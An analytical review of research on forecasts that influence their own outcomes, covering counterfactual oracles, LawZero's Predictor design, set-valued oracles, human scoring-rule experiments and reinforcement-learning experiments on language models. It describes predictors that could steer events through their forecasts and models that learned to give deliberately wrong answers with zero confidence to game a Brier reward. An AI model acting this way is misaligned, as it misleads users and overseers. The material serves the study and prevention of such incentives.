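The argument from antichess is a strong reply to the suggestion that a predictor will develop a hidden goal unrelated to prediction, but it is weaker if the goal is to get the best score. One model might report its belief, while another searches for the report with the highest expected score, taking into account the report's effects. When the training data is an archive that reports can't change, the second model also does best by reporting its belief. The argument doesn't apply here because both models make the same predictions and have the same loss, and seeking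 the best score requires no deceptive behavior during training.

The remaining argument against the score-seeking model is that it needs extra mechanisms to represent its own influence and search through possible reports. These bring no benefit on archive data, so training is unlikely to produce them. But the archive contains writing by people who think about the effects of their own forecasts, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. A model may have to learn to reason in the same way to predict that writing well. Whether it would then apply that reasoning to its own forecasts is an open question.

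The case for indifference is also limited because developers usually train language models further after they have learned to predict text. porby accepts that heavy reinforcement learning with distant rewards could produce unpredictable goals, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether models trained on human feedback still count as predictors. If a model has been trained only on an archive, no one can tell from its record there whether it is indifferent to the effects of its forecasts. Both kinds of model would forecast frost the same way, and they would differ only when they believed that their forecasts could change the event.

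## Designs meant to leave a predictor nothing to choose

A predictor's record on an archive can't show whether it would choose forecasts for their effects, so some researchers try to design systems that have no opportunity or no reason to do so. Researchers can score the predictor only when its forecast had no effect, keep the effects of forecasts out of its training, or use a fixed rule to decide which of several correct answers it reports.

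Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives an example on which we can compare them. A founder asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, which will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. With no answer, the chance of success is 0.4. If the system announces a single number p, the chance becomes

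f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

Three announcements would be correct: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable, because a slightly lower number would lead towards 0.1 and a slightly higher one towards 0.9.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", which receives a score only for answers that nobody reads. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally triggers an "erasure", which hides the answer from everyone. After an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down before reading its answer.

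An oracle that maximises its reward can ignore the occasions without an erasure, because it gets zero whatever it answers. After an erasure, its answer can't affect the outcome because nobody has seen it. McCarthy's assumption therefore holds whenever the answer is scored, and the best report is the event's probability when nobody reads the answer. For the startup, this is 0.4. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the world where people read the answer has no effect on the oracle's reward, which removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies. The oracle still picks its report to maximise its score, but it can't raise its score by changing the event.

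Answers that people read still change events. If the investors read 0.4, the startup's chance falls to 0.31. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the resulting error by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if investors saw a prediction of 6, whereas a prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

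The operators also have to be able to score answers they haven't seen. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must still test the treatment after an erasure. They must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could predict that people would read the second one's answer, and its own best answer would then depend on their reaction. The same problem arises if several companies run oracles on one question and erase answers at different times.

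Heitzig objects that a probability calculated on the assumption that no one reads the answer is for the wrong situation. Once the founder reads the answer, that assumption is false. If her success depends on what she and her investors believe, reading it may change her chance of success, and 0.4 is only the probability if she never learns the answer.

This is a good objection if she wants to know what will happen, but sometimes people want to know what will happen unless they act. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that predictions of risks should be self-negating. In the pandemic example, a counterfactual oracle would report that an outbreak is certain, and the government would prevent it by imposing distancing. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so the operators don't have to discard real answers.

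A more serious weakness is that the design assumes an oracle with no preferences beyond its reward. Suppose the oracle also has a slight dislike of the event, with k = 0.01 in the earlier notation. If the operators erase 1% of answers, and each percentage point in a published report moves the event's probability by 0.3 points, its best report is too low by

(0.99 × 0.3 × 0.01) / (2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.15.

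That is an error of 15 percentage points, caused by a preference that would have little effect if every answer were scored. Misreporting can lower the oracle's score only the one time in a hundred that its answer is erased, but it influences readers the other 99 times. The operators could reduce the error to about 0.15 percentage points by multiplying the score for erased answers by 100.

### Keeping consequences out of training

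The nonprofit LawZero wants to build a predictor that has no such preferences. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component of its design, called the Predictor. Developers would train it on a fixed set of statements to approximate a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach by updating broad starting assumptions on all of those statements. Most of the statements record who said what. For example, one might record that a certain society claimed the Earth is flat, and the Predictor would have to judge separately whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating the people who wrote the text, including their goals.

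The training has to be consequence-invariant, so developers also cannot select the version of the Predictor with the best record on live outcomes. They may record the effects of its forecasts, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues also define this condition mathematically. It requires training to treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike under any swap of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the probabilities in the starting assumptions. In their example, a marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the forecast announced for it, if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A Predictor could steer the marker to +5 using only correct forecasts, by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever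 it was to the right.

A Predictor that is unchanged by swapping left and right can't do this, because any pull to the right at −3 requires an equal pull to the left at +3. It could still steer the marker back to 0, since that goal is the same in both directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also say that the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

### Releasing a forecast

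The Predictor doesn't select the announcement. A separate program queries it for the startup's probability of success if the system announced 0.1, 0.4, or 0.9, and the outputs trace out the reaction function. Bengio and colleagues treat each announcement as an intervention, a value set from outside. An announcement of 0.1 would ordinarily be evidence that the system had found something wrong with the startup, but an imposed 0.1 is not, so it changes only the Predictor's forecast of what happens next.

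*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier overview of the design, describes the same kind of question. Heitzig cites this overview when he objects to counterfactual answers, but his objection fits it poorly because the question concerns an answer that the system does announce. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. One difficulty is that the system announces only one number, so nobody observes what would have happened if it had announced a different one.

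The program then looks for a number that would still be correct once announced. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, which may include preferring the number with the lowest predicted chance of harm. If there are none, it can release the number that comes closest to being correct. It also withholds any forecast that would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with saying nothing. This assumes that silence is safe, which may not be true for a bank whose depositors were expecting a forecast.

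For the startup, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all pass the correctness test. If the designers have listed business failure as a harm, the program announces 0.9. If they worry more about investors putting their savings into a new company, it may announce 0.1. The choice has therefore moved from the network to the program and the people who wrote its criteria, and the designers' preference about outcomes, not the Predictor's, now determines the report.

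In the pandemic example, the government acts only on a report above 0.5, so whether there is an outbreak depends on the criterion the program uses to choose its report. A program that chose the most accurate number would announce 0.5. The outbreak would then happen, and the report would be off by 0.5. A program that put preventing harm first could announce 0.51, which would prevent the outbreak and be off by 0.51.

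Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any agency at this stage should be explicit and audited. Moving the choice into written criteria is an improvement, because people can read the criteria and object to them, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a network. But a founder who hears only "0.9" may take it for a disinterested forecast if she isn't told that 0.1 would also have been correct.

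### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor that understates harms and so gets past the program's checks. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the checks in place, deploying it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with permanent silence. (The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

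They sort Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof adds up the bands, so the result is only as good as the argument that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either number in practice.

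The argument about C is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for being dangerous, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident. The argument about R is that these harms require many coordinated errors. For example, a safety check on a mental-health chatbot might have to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

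Bengio and colleagues say this figure is only illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure may greatly understate R, because a network that generalises from its data is unlikely to make independent errors. One learned mistake, such as treating flattering messages as harmless, could produce thousands of errors.

The bound also gives little protection against a forecast that starts a bank run. One announcement may be enough, and if 0.9 would be correct once announced, the Predictor can announce it without making an error, which leaves only the program's criteria to protect the bank.

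Bengio and colleagues list other limits of their work. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or interactions between several Predictors. Its standard is an ideal reasoner with the same data, who might also fail to recognise a hazard. The paper gives requirements for labelling statements by source but no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes an AI built to predict honestly "without pursuing goals of its own". The paper supports only the narrower claim that hidden goals are unlikely if C and R are as small as it argues.

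### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice among correct answers while still letting its forecasts influence events, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them. By reporting 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the oracle settles something about the founder's future that her question left open. Heitzig writes that "choosing among them is an act", and worries that a capable system could learn to use this discretion for its own ends, so his oracle reports a set of probabilities.

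One could require only that the startup's chance of success, once the system has announced the set, lies somewhere inside it. But a set containing only 0.1 meets this requirement, and so do a set containing only 0.9 and the whole range from 0 to 1. Heitzig therefore asks for more. A founder who hears "0.1 to 0.4" might settle on 0.2 and act as if that had been the answer. He requires the set C to contain exactly the probabilities that can result when readers adopt some part of it:

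C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

Here f(C′) is the chance of success if readers adopt the set C′. A larger set has more subsets, so it can only produce more results, and the Knaster–Tarski theorem then guarantees that a smallest set satisfies the equation. The oracle always reports this set, called the least fixed point. If forecasts don't affect the event, as with the fruit grower's frost, this set contains only the ordinary probability.

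To find the set for the startup, we start with no answer. The chance is then 0.4, so 0.4 must be in the set. If readers adopt 0.4, the chance becomes 0.31, so that must be in the set too. Adopting 0.31 leads to 0.23, then 0.17 and 0.14, and the sequence approaches 0.1. Readers may also adopt combinations of these numbers, so the set must include the resulting chances.

Heitzig proves that if the oracle may report only intervals, the answer runs from the no-answer probability to the correct forecast that this sequence approaches. For the startup, that is 0.1 to 0.4. The proof assumes that f has no jumps, that a higher single number never makes success less likely, and that announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing the individual numbers in it.

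The last assumption fails in his own detailed calculation, where a wide range unsettles the founder and moves her chance back towards 0.4. If the set doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest one in that calculation consists of every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40.

A set gives the founder less information than a single probability. If she would give up at any chance below 0.3, she can't decide from "0.1 to 0.4". The set also leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, so she doesn't learn that a confident forecast would make her likely to succeed. Heitzig defends this omission because someone who starts from no answer and keeps correcting it would never reach those numbers. He also offers an even-handed version, the smallest such set that includes every correct single forecast. For the startup this is 0.1 to 0.9, which gives her almost no information.

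Ranges may be more useful for safety checks. A program could release a forecast only if the top of the range for the probability of harm was below a set threshold, and otherwise withhold the forecast or refer the decision to someone else.

### Who chose the rule

Heitzig's claim that choosing among correct answers is an act needs a qualification, because a predictor that learns by refitting also ends up at one of them without needing any preference of its own.

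If a rule fixed in advance is enough to remove the oracle's discretion, the oracle could also report a single number. For example, the rule "start from the no-answer probability and correct it until it stops changing" gives 0.1, which is also one end of Heitzig's interval. His interval shows readers some of the uncertainty that their own reactions create, but it doesn't limit the oracle's discretion any more than the simpler rule does.

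The rule can matter a great deal. The table shows the founder's chance of success under five rules, assuming readers react to a range as they would to its midpoint. That assumption satisfies the conditions for the interval result.

| Rule | Report | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as if nobody will read it | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| Correct that answer until it stops changing | 0.1 | 0.10 |
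| Pick the correct answer with the least predicted failure | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Report the smallest self-consistent interval | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Report the smallest one that includes every correct answer | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.42 |

A designer who knew the reaction function could choose a rule to get a particular outcome. Heitzig's rules don't favour success or failure as such. If the founder asked for the probability of failure, the smallest interval would be 0.6 to 0.9, the mirror image of the original answer. But someone still has to choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision and leaves it open. Using one rule for every question makes it harder to steer outcomes, because a rule that helps one startup may harm another.

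The network that estimates the reaction function can still affect the result. If its estimate of the no-answer probability is 0.79, the oracle reports 0.1 to 0.79, and the startup's chance of success becomes 0.35. If the estimate is 0.81, the oracle reports 0.81 to 0.9, and the chance becomes 0.86.

Accurate estimates are therefore essential, but it is hard to reward an oracle for a good set. If it earned a point whenever the resulting probability fell inside the set, its best report would always be the full range from 0 to 1. If it also lost points for a wide set, it would have to weigh width against the risk of being wrong, which would give it a choice again.

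Heitzig solves this by scoring the network's prediction of what will happen after the system announces a given set. That prediction is a single probability, so the logarithmic rule works as usual, as long as no training signal passes back through the search for the set.

However, the network gets feedback only on the set that the system announces. Suppose the network wrongly estimates that announcing 0.4 would start a climb towards 0.9. The oracle would then report 0.4 to 0.9, and the startup's chance would become 0.61. Since 0.61 is inside the reported range, the report would seem right. Scoring would correct the network's prediction for that range, but it wouldn't directly reveal the mistake about 0.4. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to unannounced answers as an open question. The most direct method would be to give similar founders different answers and compare the results, but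 some of their companies would then fail because of the answer they were given.

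## Experiments with people who are scored while holding a stake

The newspaper can't tell an honest fruit grower from a calculating one, because it doesn't know her credence. Experimenters can reduce this problem by asking about dice or urns whose probabilities they know. They can then vary the payments between groups for the same events and see whether the reports differ.

### Dice with a bonus attached

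*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) describes a laboratory version of the grower's problem. The researchers recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where a favourable exchange rate let them offer large rewards. Each participant picked one of 149 rows in a table for each of 30 events that might result from rolling two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. Each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't, calculated with the Brier rule, so picking a row amounted to reporting a probability. The experimenter then drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone according to the rows they had picked for it.

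The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a graduate's average monthly starting salary. Two groups received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. Two more received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event, and a winning bet paid two or four times the amount bet. The last group imagined earning the tenfold payments but received a flat fee.

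The table shows typical reports for the events whose probabilities were easiest to work out, calculated from the curves that Armantier and Treich fitted to their data.

| Group | True probability 15% | True probability 80% | True probability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 74% | 84% |
| Tenfold payments | 40% | 61% | 67% |
| Imagined payments | 18% | 78% | 88% |
| Small bonus | 25% | 69% | 79% |
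| Large bonus | 26% | 64% | 74% |
| Bets that double | 30% | 69% | 78% |
| Bets that quadruple | 27% | 64% | 73% |

The control group's reports leaned towards 50%, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people. Multiplying the payments by ten made this bias much larger, although under a common model of risk aversion it should have changed nothing. For a 90% event, a participant in the tenfold group who reported 67% instead of 90% received about 4,000 francs less if the event happened and 14,400 francs more if it didn't. This insurance cost her about 2,100 francs on average, or nearly $5.

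The bonuses should lower the reports of risk-averse people, just as a gain from frost would lower the grower's report. Reports did fall for likely events. The typical report for a 90% event was 84% without a bonus, 79% with the small bonus and 74% with the large one, although the dice were the same.

The rest of the pattern fits the theory less well. With the small bonus, a participant who reports 25% receives 3,750 francs whether or not the event happens. She should therefore report a 25% event honestly, exaggerate less likely events and understate more likely ones. The fitted curve instead switches from exaggerating to understating at 42.5%. With the large bonus, she is better off if the event happens, whatever she reports, so she should understate every probability. Participants instead exaggerated probabilities below about 39%, and typically reported 26% for a 15% event.

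The betting groups should have behaved like Kadane and Winkler's trader, whose best report was the market price. A participant who bets only part of her money should report exactly 50% if winning bets double, or 25% if they quadruple, whatever she believes. Reports in these groups varied less with the true probability than in the control group, but they still varied a lot. Participants also bet on unlikely events and held money back on likely ones. They seem to have used their bets and reports to partly offset each other.

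### Hedging between a guess and an action

Many economic experiments pay people both for playing a game and for predicting how others will play it, which gives them a similar opportunity to hedge. *Belief elicitation in experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people take that opportunity.

In their first game, a player could take a safe payoff of 10 points or cooperate, which paid 14 if a partner cooperated in return and 7 if not. Participants also guessed how many of the nine others in the room would cooperate in return. The experimenters paid 30 people for both tasks and another 30 for only one, drawn at random, so that a good result in one task couldn't make up for a bad one in the other. If the first group hedged, more of them should have cooperated, or those who did should have given lower guesses. Neither happened. In the first group, 16 people cooperated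 and their guesses averaged 6.1, compared with 17 people and an average of 6.2 in the second.

The second game made the hedge much easier to see. Two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing if their choices matched. Otherwise, the one who chose X got 16 points and the one who chose Y got 14. Each could earn up to 15 more by guessing the other's choice. A player who chose X and confidently guessed that her partner would also choose X was sure of at least 15 points. If she chose Y and made the same guess, she would get either 29 points or nothing.

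When both tasks paid, 13 of 40 participants made a confident guess that hedged their own choice, compared with 12 of 74 when only one task paid. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but the questionnaires afterwards support it. In the first group, 15 people explained how the hedge worked, and 11 of them had used it. In the second, only 2 people mentioned it. So people treat a stated belief as part of a larger payoff problem, at least when the problem is simple and the gain is obvious.

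Some participants who noticed the hedge expected others to use it by choosing X, so they chose Y and confidently guessed X. These guesses may have been sincere. The payment for guessing had changed participants' credences about how others would play, as well as what they could gain by misreporting those credences.

### How much of the bias is confusion

A report can differ from the true probability without the participant intending it. Armantier and Treich divided their 30 events into three sets with the same probabilities but different arithmetic. In the easiest set, the dice gave a number from 1 to 100 and the event was a range of numbers. In the hardest, participants had to work out the chances for the sum of the two dice. The control group's typical report for a 90% event was 84% in the easiest set and 76% in the hardest. Harder arithmetic moved the report by more than the small bonus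 did, even though the payments stayed the same.

Armantier and Treich suggest that participants disliked odds they found unclear. But people who couldn't do the sum may have had credences closer to one half, so their reports may have been honest. The effect of the bonuses is better evidence that people chose their reports with the payoff in mind, because every group faced the same sums.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tried to separate confusion from incentives in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They used the binarized scoring rule, a newer method that rewards people with chances of winning a fixed prize. As in the lottery procedure described earlier, a person's attitude to risk shouldn't affect her answer.

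In one experiment, students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and were asked to report that chance. If it was 80%, an honest report gave an 84% chance of winning $8. A report of 70% lowered this to 83%, and a report of 50% gave a 75% chance whichever urn the computer had selected. Every student was told in the instructions that honesty gave the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 received different amounts of further information. The table leaves out cases where the chance of a red urn was 50%.

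| Information about the payments | False reports | False reports between the truth and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 53% | 28% |
| The same, with a calculator to combine them | 40% | 17% |
| A verbal description of the method | 28% | 11% |
| No details | 20% | 6% |

Participants who could see what each report would pay were more than twice as likely to misreport a number they had just been given. In another group, who saw their chances of winning only after each round, the share of false reports across all urns rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. One participant said they mostly reported 50% because it gave a 75% chance of the prize "regardless of which urn was selected".

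Participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported, and the same was true in a smaller test with the Brier rule. This casts some doubt on whether risk aversion fully explains the bias in Armantier and Treich's control group. In the smaller test, showing participants the payments also increased false reports, from 26% to 39%.

Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the false reports in the first row to the task itself, because that share remained when participants knew no details of the payments. They attribute another 25% to difficulty combining the two chances of winning, which the calculator reduced, and the remaining 37% to other features of the payments, such as the opportunity to hedge. The split between the 25% and the 37% is uncertain because the calculator's effect was barely distinguishable from chance.

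A report that comes from confusion can still be calculated rather than sincere. Another participant left each chance at 75%, mistakenly thinking this would make the most money, when honest reports would have done better. If we count such mistakes as choices, about 62% of the false reports were responses to the payments.

Danz and colleagues also removed the question about beliefs and offered participants only the list of paired chances, which amounts to Savage's menu without the labels. A large majority didn't pick the item with the best overall chance of winning, and their picks leaned towards the safe one. People can treat a report as a pick from a menu, as in elicitation theory, but many don't pick the item from which the theory would recover their credence.

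The effect also appears when people have to estimate the probability themselves. In another experiment, 142 students competed at adding numbers and then reported the probability that they had come first in their group of four. Among those who saw no payment figures, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women with similar results. Among those who saw the figures, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

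Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards 50%. They checked the analysis but did not test whether new participants would behave the same way. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews many such experiments and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

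### Correcting the reports

If researchers can't prevent the bias, they might be able to correct for it. In 2009, Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed first asking each person about events with known probabilities. The researcher plots a curve from the true probabilities to the person's reports, then uses it in reverse to infer their credences about other events.

Armantier and Treich point out that the curve depends on which known events the researcher uses. Their control group's curve for the easiest events would correct the typical report of 76% for a 90% event in the hardest set to only about 83%. An unknown stake causes a similar error. The same curve would correct the large-bonus group's report of 74% to about 80%, when the true probability was 90%. A researcher who knew about the bonus could draw a separate curve for it, but outside the laboratory people's stakes are often hidden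 and much larger than the payment for a forecast.

Paying for only one randomly chosen task, as Blanco and colleagues did, in theory removes the opportunity to hedge. A few of their participants still guessed against their own choice to be certain of being right in one of the two tasks. This gave them a known 50% chance of being paid, which they preferred to relying on their opinion of a stranger.

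The remaining option is not to pay for accuracy. Armantier and Treich's participants gave less biased reports when the payments were imaginary, but their answers were more erratic and more often on the wrong side of 50%. A more recent online experiment by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared two theoretically sound payment methods with simply asking people. According to a summary on a research blog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the payment methods didn't always produce better data, despite their theoretical advantages.

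### Influence and unpaid answers

In the experiments by Armantier and Treich, Blanco and colleagues, and Danz and colleagues, participants' reports could not change the event or reach anyone who might act on those reports. So these experiments don't show whether people would exaggerate to make an event more predictable, like the forecaster who reports 0.675 when 0.6 would be correct. The bonus for a dice roll affected reports only because participants cared about risk or misunderstood the payments.

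The experiments also can't show that an unpaid statement of belief is a choice. When payments change a report, we learn that the paid report depended on them, but not that the same person would calculate without payment. In Danz and colleagues' group without payment details, half of the participants repeated the true probability every time, compared with 15% of those who saw the details. The participants in that half may just have said what they thought, or they may have followed the instruction that honesty gave the best chance of a prize. Armantier and Treich's group with imaginary payments doesn't settle the question either, because its members still picked rows from a payment table and were told to choose as if the money were real.

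Even a plain question with no payment wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because someone with nothing to gain by misreporting has no reason to do it. A better test would give an unpaid speaker a reason to mislead. An experimenter could tell her that a listener will make a decision based on her answer, and vary whether she benefits from that decision while keeping the evidence the same. If her answer changed, it would be a choice in that situation, though she might still say what she believes when nothing depends on it.

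## Experiments on trained models

The participants in those experiments couldn't influence the dice or urns they were betting on. Researchers can give a trained model influence over the outcomes it predicts, and they decide exactly what its training rewards. They can also change the reward, train the same model again and see whether its reports change.

### Predictors that change their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe early experiments on tasks in which a system could improve its score either by doing the task well or by changing the data it would face later. They called an incentive hidden if it existed but the system behaved as if it didn't, and looked for training methods that would reveal such incentives.

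In one task, a predictor states two numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. The true values vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the predictor states more than 0.5 for one value, the other will be zero at the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss at that step, but lets the predictor avoid any loss on the other value at the next.

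In another task, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice. Defecting raises its current reward by half a point but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The researchers trained the agent to maximise only its current reward, so it should have defected every time.

With ordinary training, the systems almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations and frequent replacement, predictors often reported probabilities above 0.5 and agents often cooperated, although the scoring had not changed.

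The predictor in the first task had no inputs and consisted only of the two numbers it output, so it couldn't have represented or wanted the effects of its predictions. Copies that happened to make their future data easier to predict scored better, so the selection process kept them. This shows that a system can change its data in ways that improve its score without choosing to.

Agents sometimes cooperated even when selection took place after every step, which was too soon to reward the later benefit of cooperating. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its current score tends to be high. Q-learning, a different learning method, led to a similar mistake in 10 of 30 runs without any selection among copies, but only when the researchers started it with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting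 and set its previous choice to cooperation.

They also tested a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving the copies between parallel versions of the task, so that when one copy invests in the future, another benefits. This restored nearly normal behaviour, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a simulated news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones and affected how often they came back, so some change in the audience was inevitable. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than others only if they were right more than 60% of the time.

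Hudson later found similar steering in small networks when training rewarded them for influencing a simulated principal. Most newer experiments use language models, and many reward them with a proper scoring rule.

### Rewarding a stated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to the same question, software scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. If each response includes a stated confidence, that number is an action, because the model samples it from the numbers it might have written and training reinforces it according to its reward.

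In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 factual questions. Each question required facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence from 0 to 1. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of its confidence.

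The table compares this reward with several alternatives on questions with both paragraphs present. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy among answers with similar confidence. Both versions trained with only a Brier reward started from the model trained for correctness.

| Training reward | Correct answers | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
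| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Brier only, training the whole response | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brier only, training the analysis and confidence | 62.0% | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The model trained only for correctness almost always reported 90–100% confidence. Its Brier loss was 0.37, the same as if it had always reported 100% confidence and been wrong 37% of the time. Adding the Brier term to its reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and barely changed the accuracy.

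This is less impressive than it looks, because a model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% would have no calibration error and a Brier loss of 0.236. The model with the combined reward did somewhat better. If we pick one of its correct answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the correct one has the higher confidence about 69% of the time. The figure is 53% for the model in the last row, so that model seems to have learned little more than how often it was right overall.

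On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the combined reward had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the original model and 0.46 for the one trained only for correctness. Its stated confidence carries information about whether it is right. But it sometimes gave incompatible answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 1, so its stated confidence isn't always a coherent credence.

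### The deliberately wrong answer

When Damani and colleagues trained the whole response using only the Brier reward, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which was perfectly accurate because the answers were never correct.

For example, suppose a model would answer a question correctly half the time. If it tries and honestly reports 0.5, its expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0, its loss is 0. McCarthy's assumption fails because the model is forecasting its own success, which it can control. The model does best by making the event predictable, like a forecaster who maximises her score by causing a bank run.

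A reward of 1 for a correct answer removes this incentive. If the model's best answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected reward for an honest attempt is

q − q(1 − q) = q².

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns zero, so trying to answer correctly is better whenever the model has any chance of success. Damani and colleagues write the expected reward as a longer expression, but it simplifies to q². The same formula appeared when a company gave its analyst a bonus of 1 if the product it launched succeeded. The model's position is similar to the analyst's because it chooses an answer and forecasts whether that answer will succeed.

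The bonus has to be large enough that an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer, which gets zero. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under four reward functions.

| Chance of success | Brier only | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and double Brier | Correctness and logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
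| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

If a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus twice the Brier loss, it can expect a higher reward from failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic rule, the threshold is about 65%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that, with this correctness reward, the weight on the Brier loss can't safely exceed 1. They also trained models on factual and mathematical questions. The models learned to fail selectively under some of the rewards that favored deliberate failure, but not under the rewards that removed this incentive.

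An incentive to fail doesn't always produce failure. Damani and colleagues tested a reward combining correctness with the logarithmic rule on a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws and predicted the next. The model learned to give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time. The instructions had offered this as a way to abstain, so the model didn't have to discover it or disobey instructions. With the same reward on the factual questions, the model still answered 59.5% correctly and showed no sign of failing on purpose. One likely reason is that training can only reinforce responses the model sometimes produces, and the model may rarely have given a bad answer with zero confidence.

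A wrong answer can also look deliberate when it isn't. One model in the same paper, trained mainly on mathematics, often found the right answer to other kinds of questions in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. This was mostly a habit from that training. Adding an instruction not to write arbitrary numbers raised the model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 43.8% to 49.8%.

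The last row of the table of training results shows another way to prevent deliberate failure. Training adjusted only the analysis and confidence, so the model got no reward for choosing an answer that was easier to forecast. This works like the stop-gradient described earlier. Accuracy was 62% with this restriction and zero without it, although both runs used the same Brier loss as the reward.

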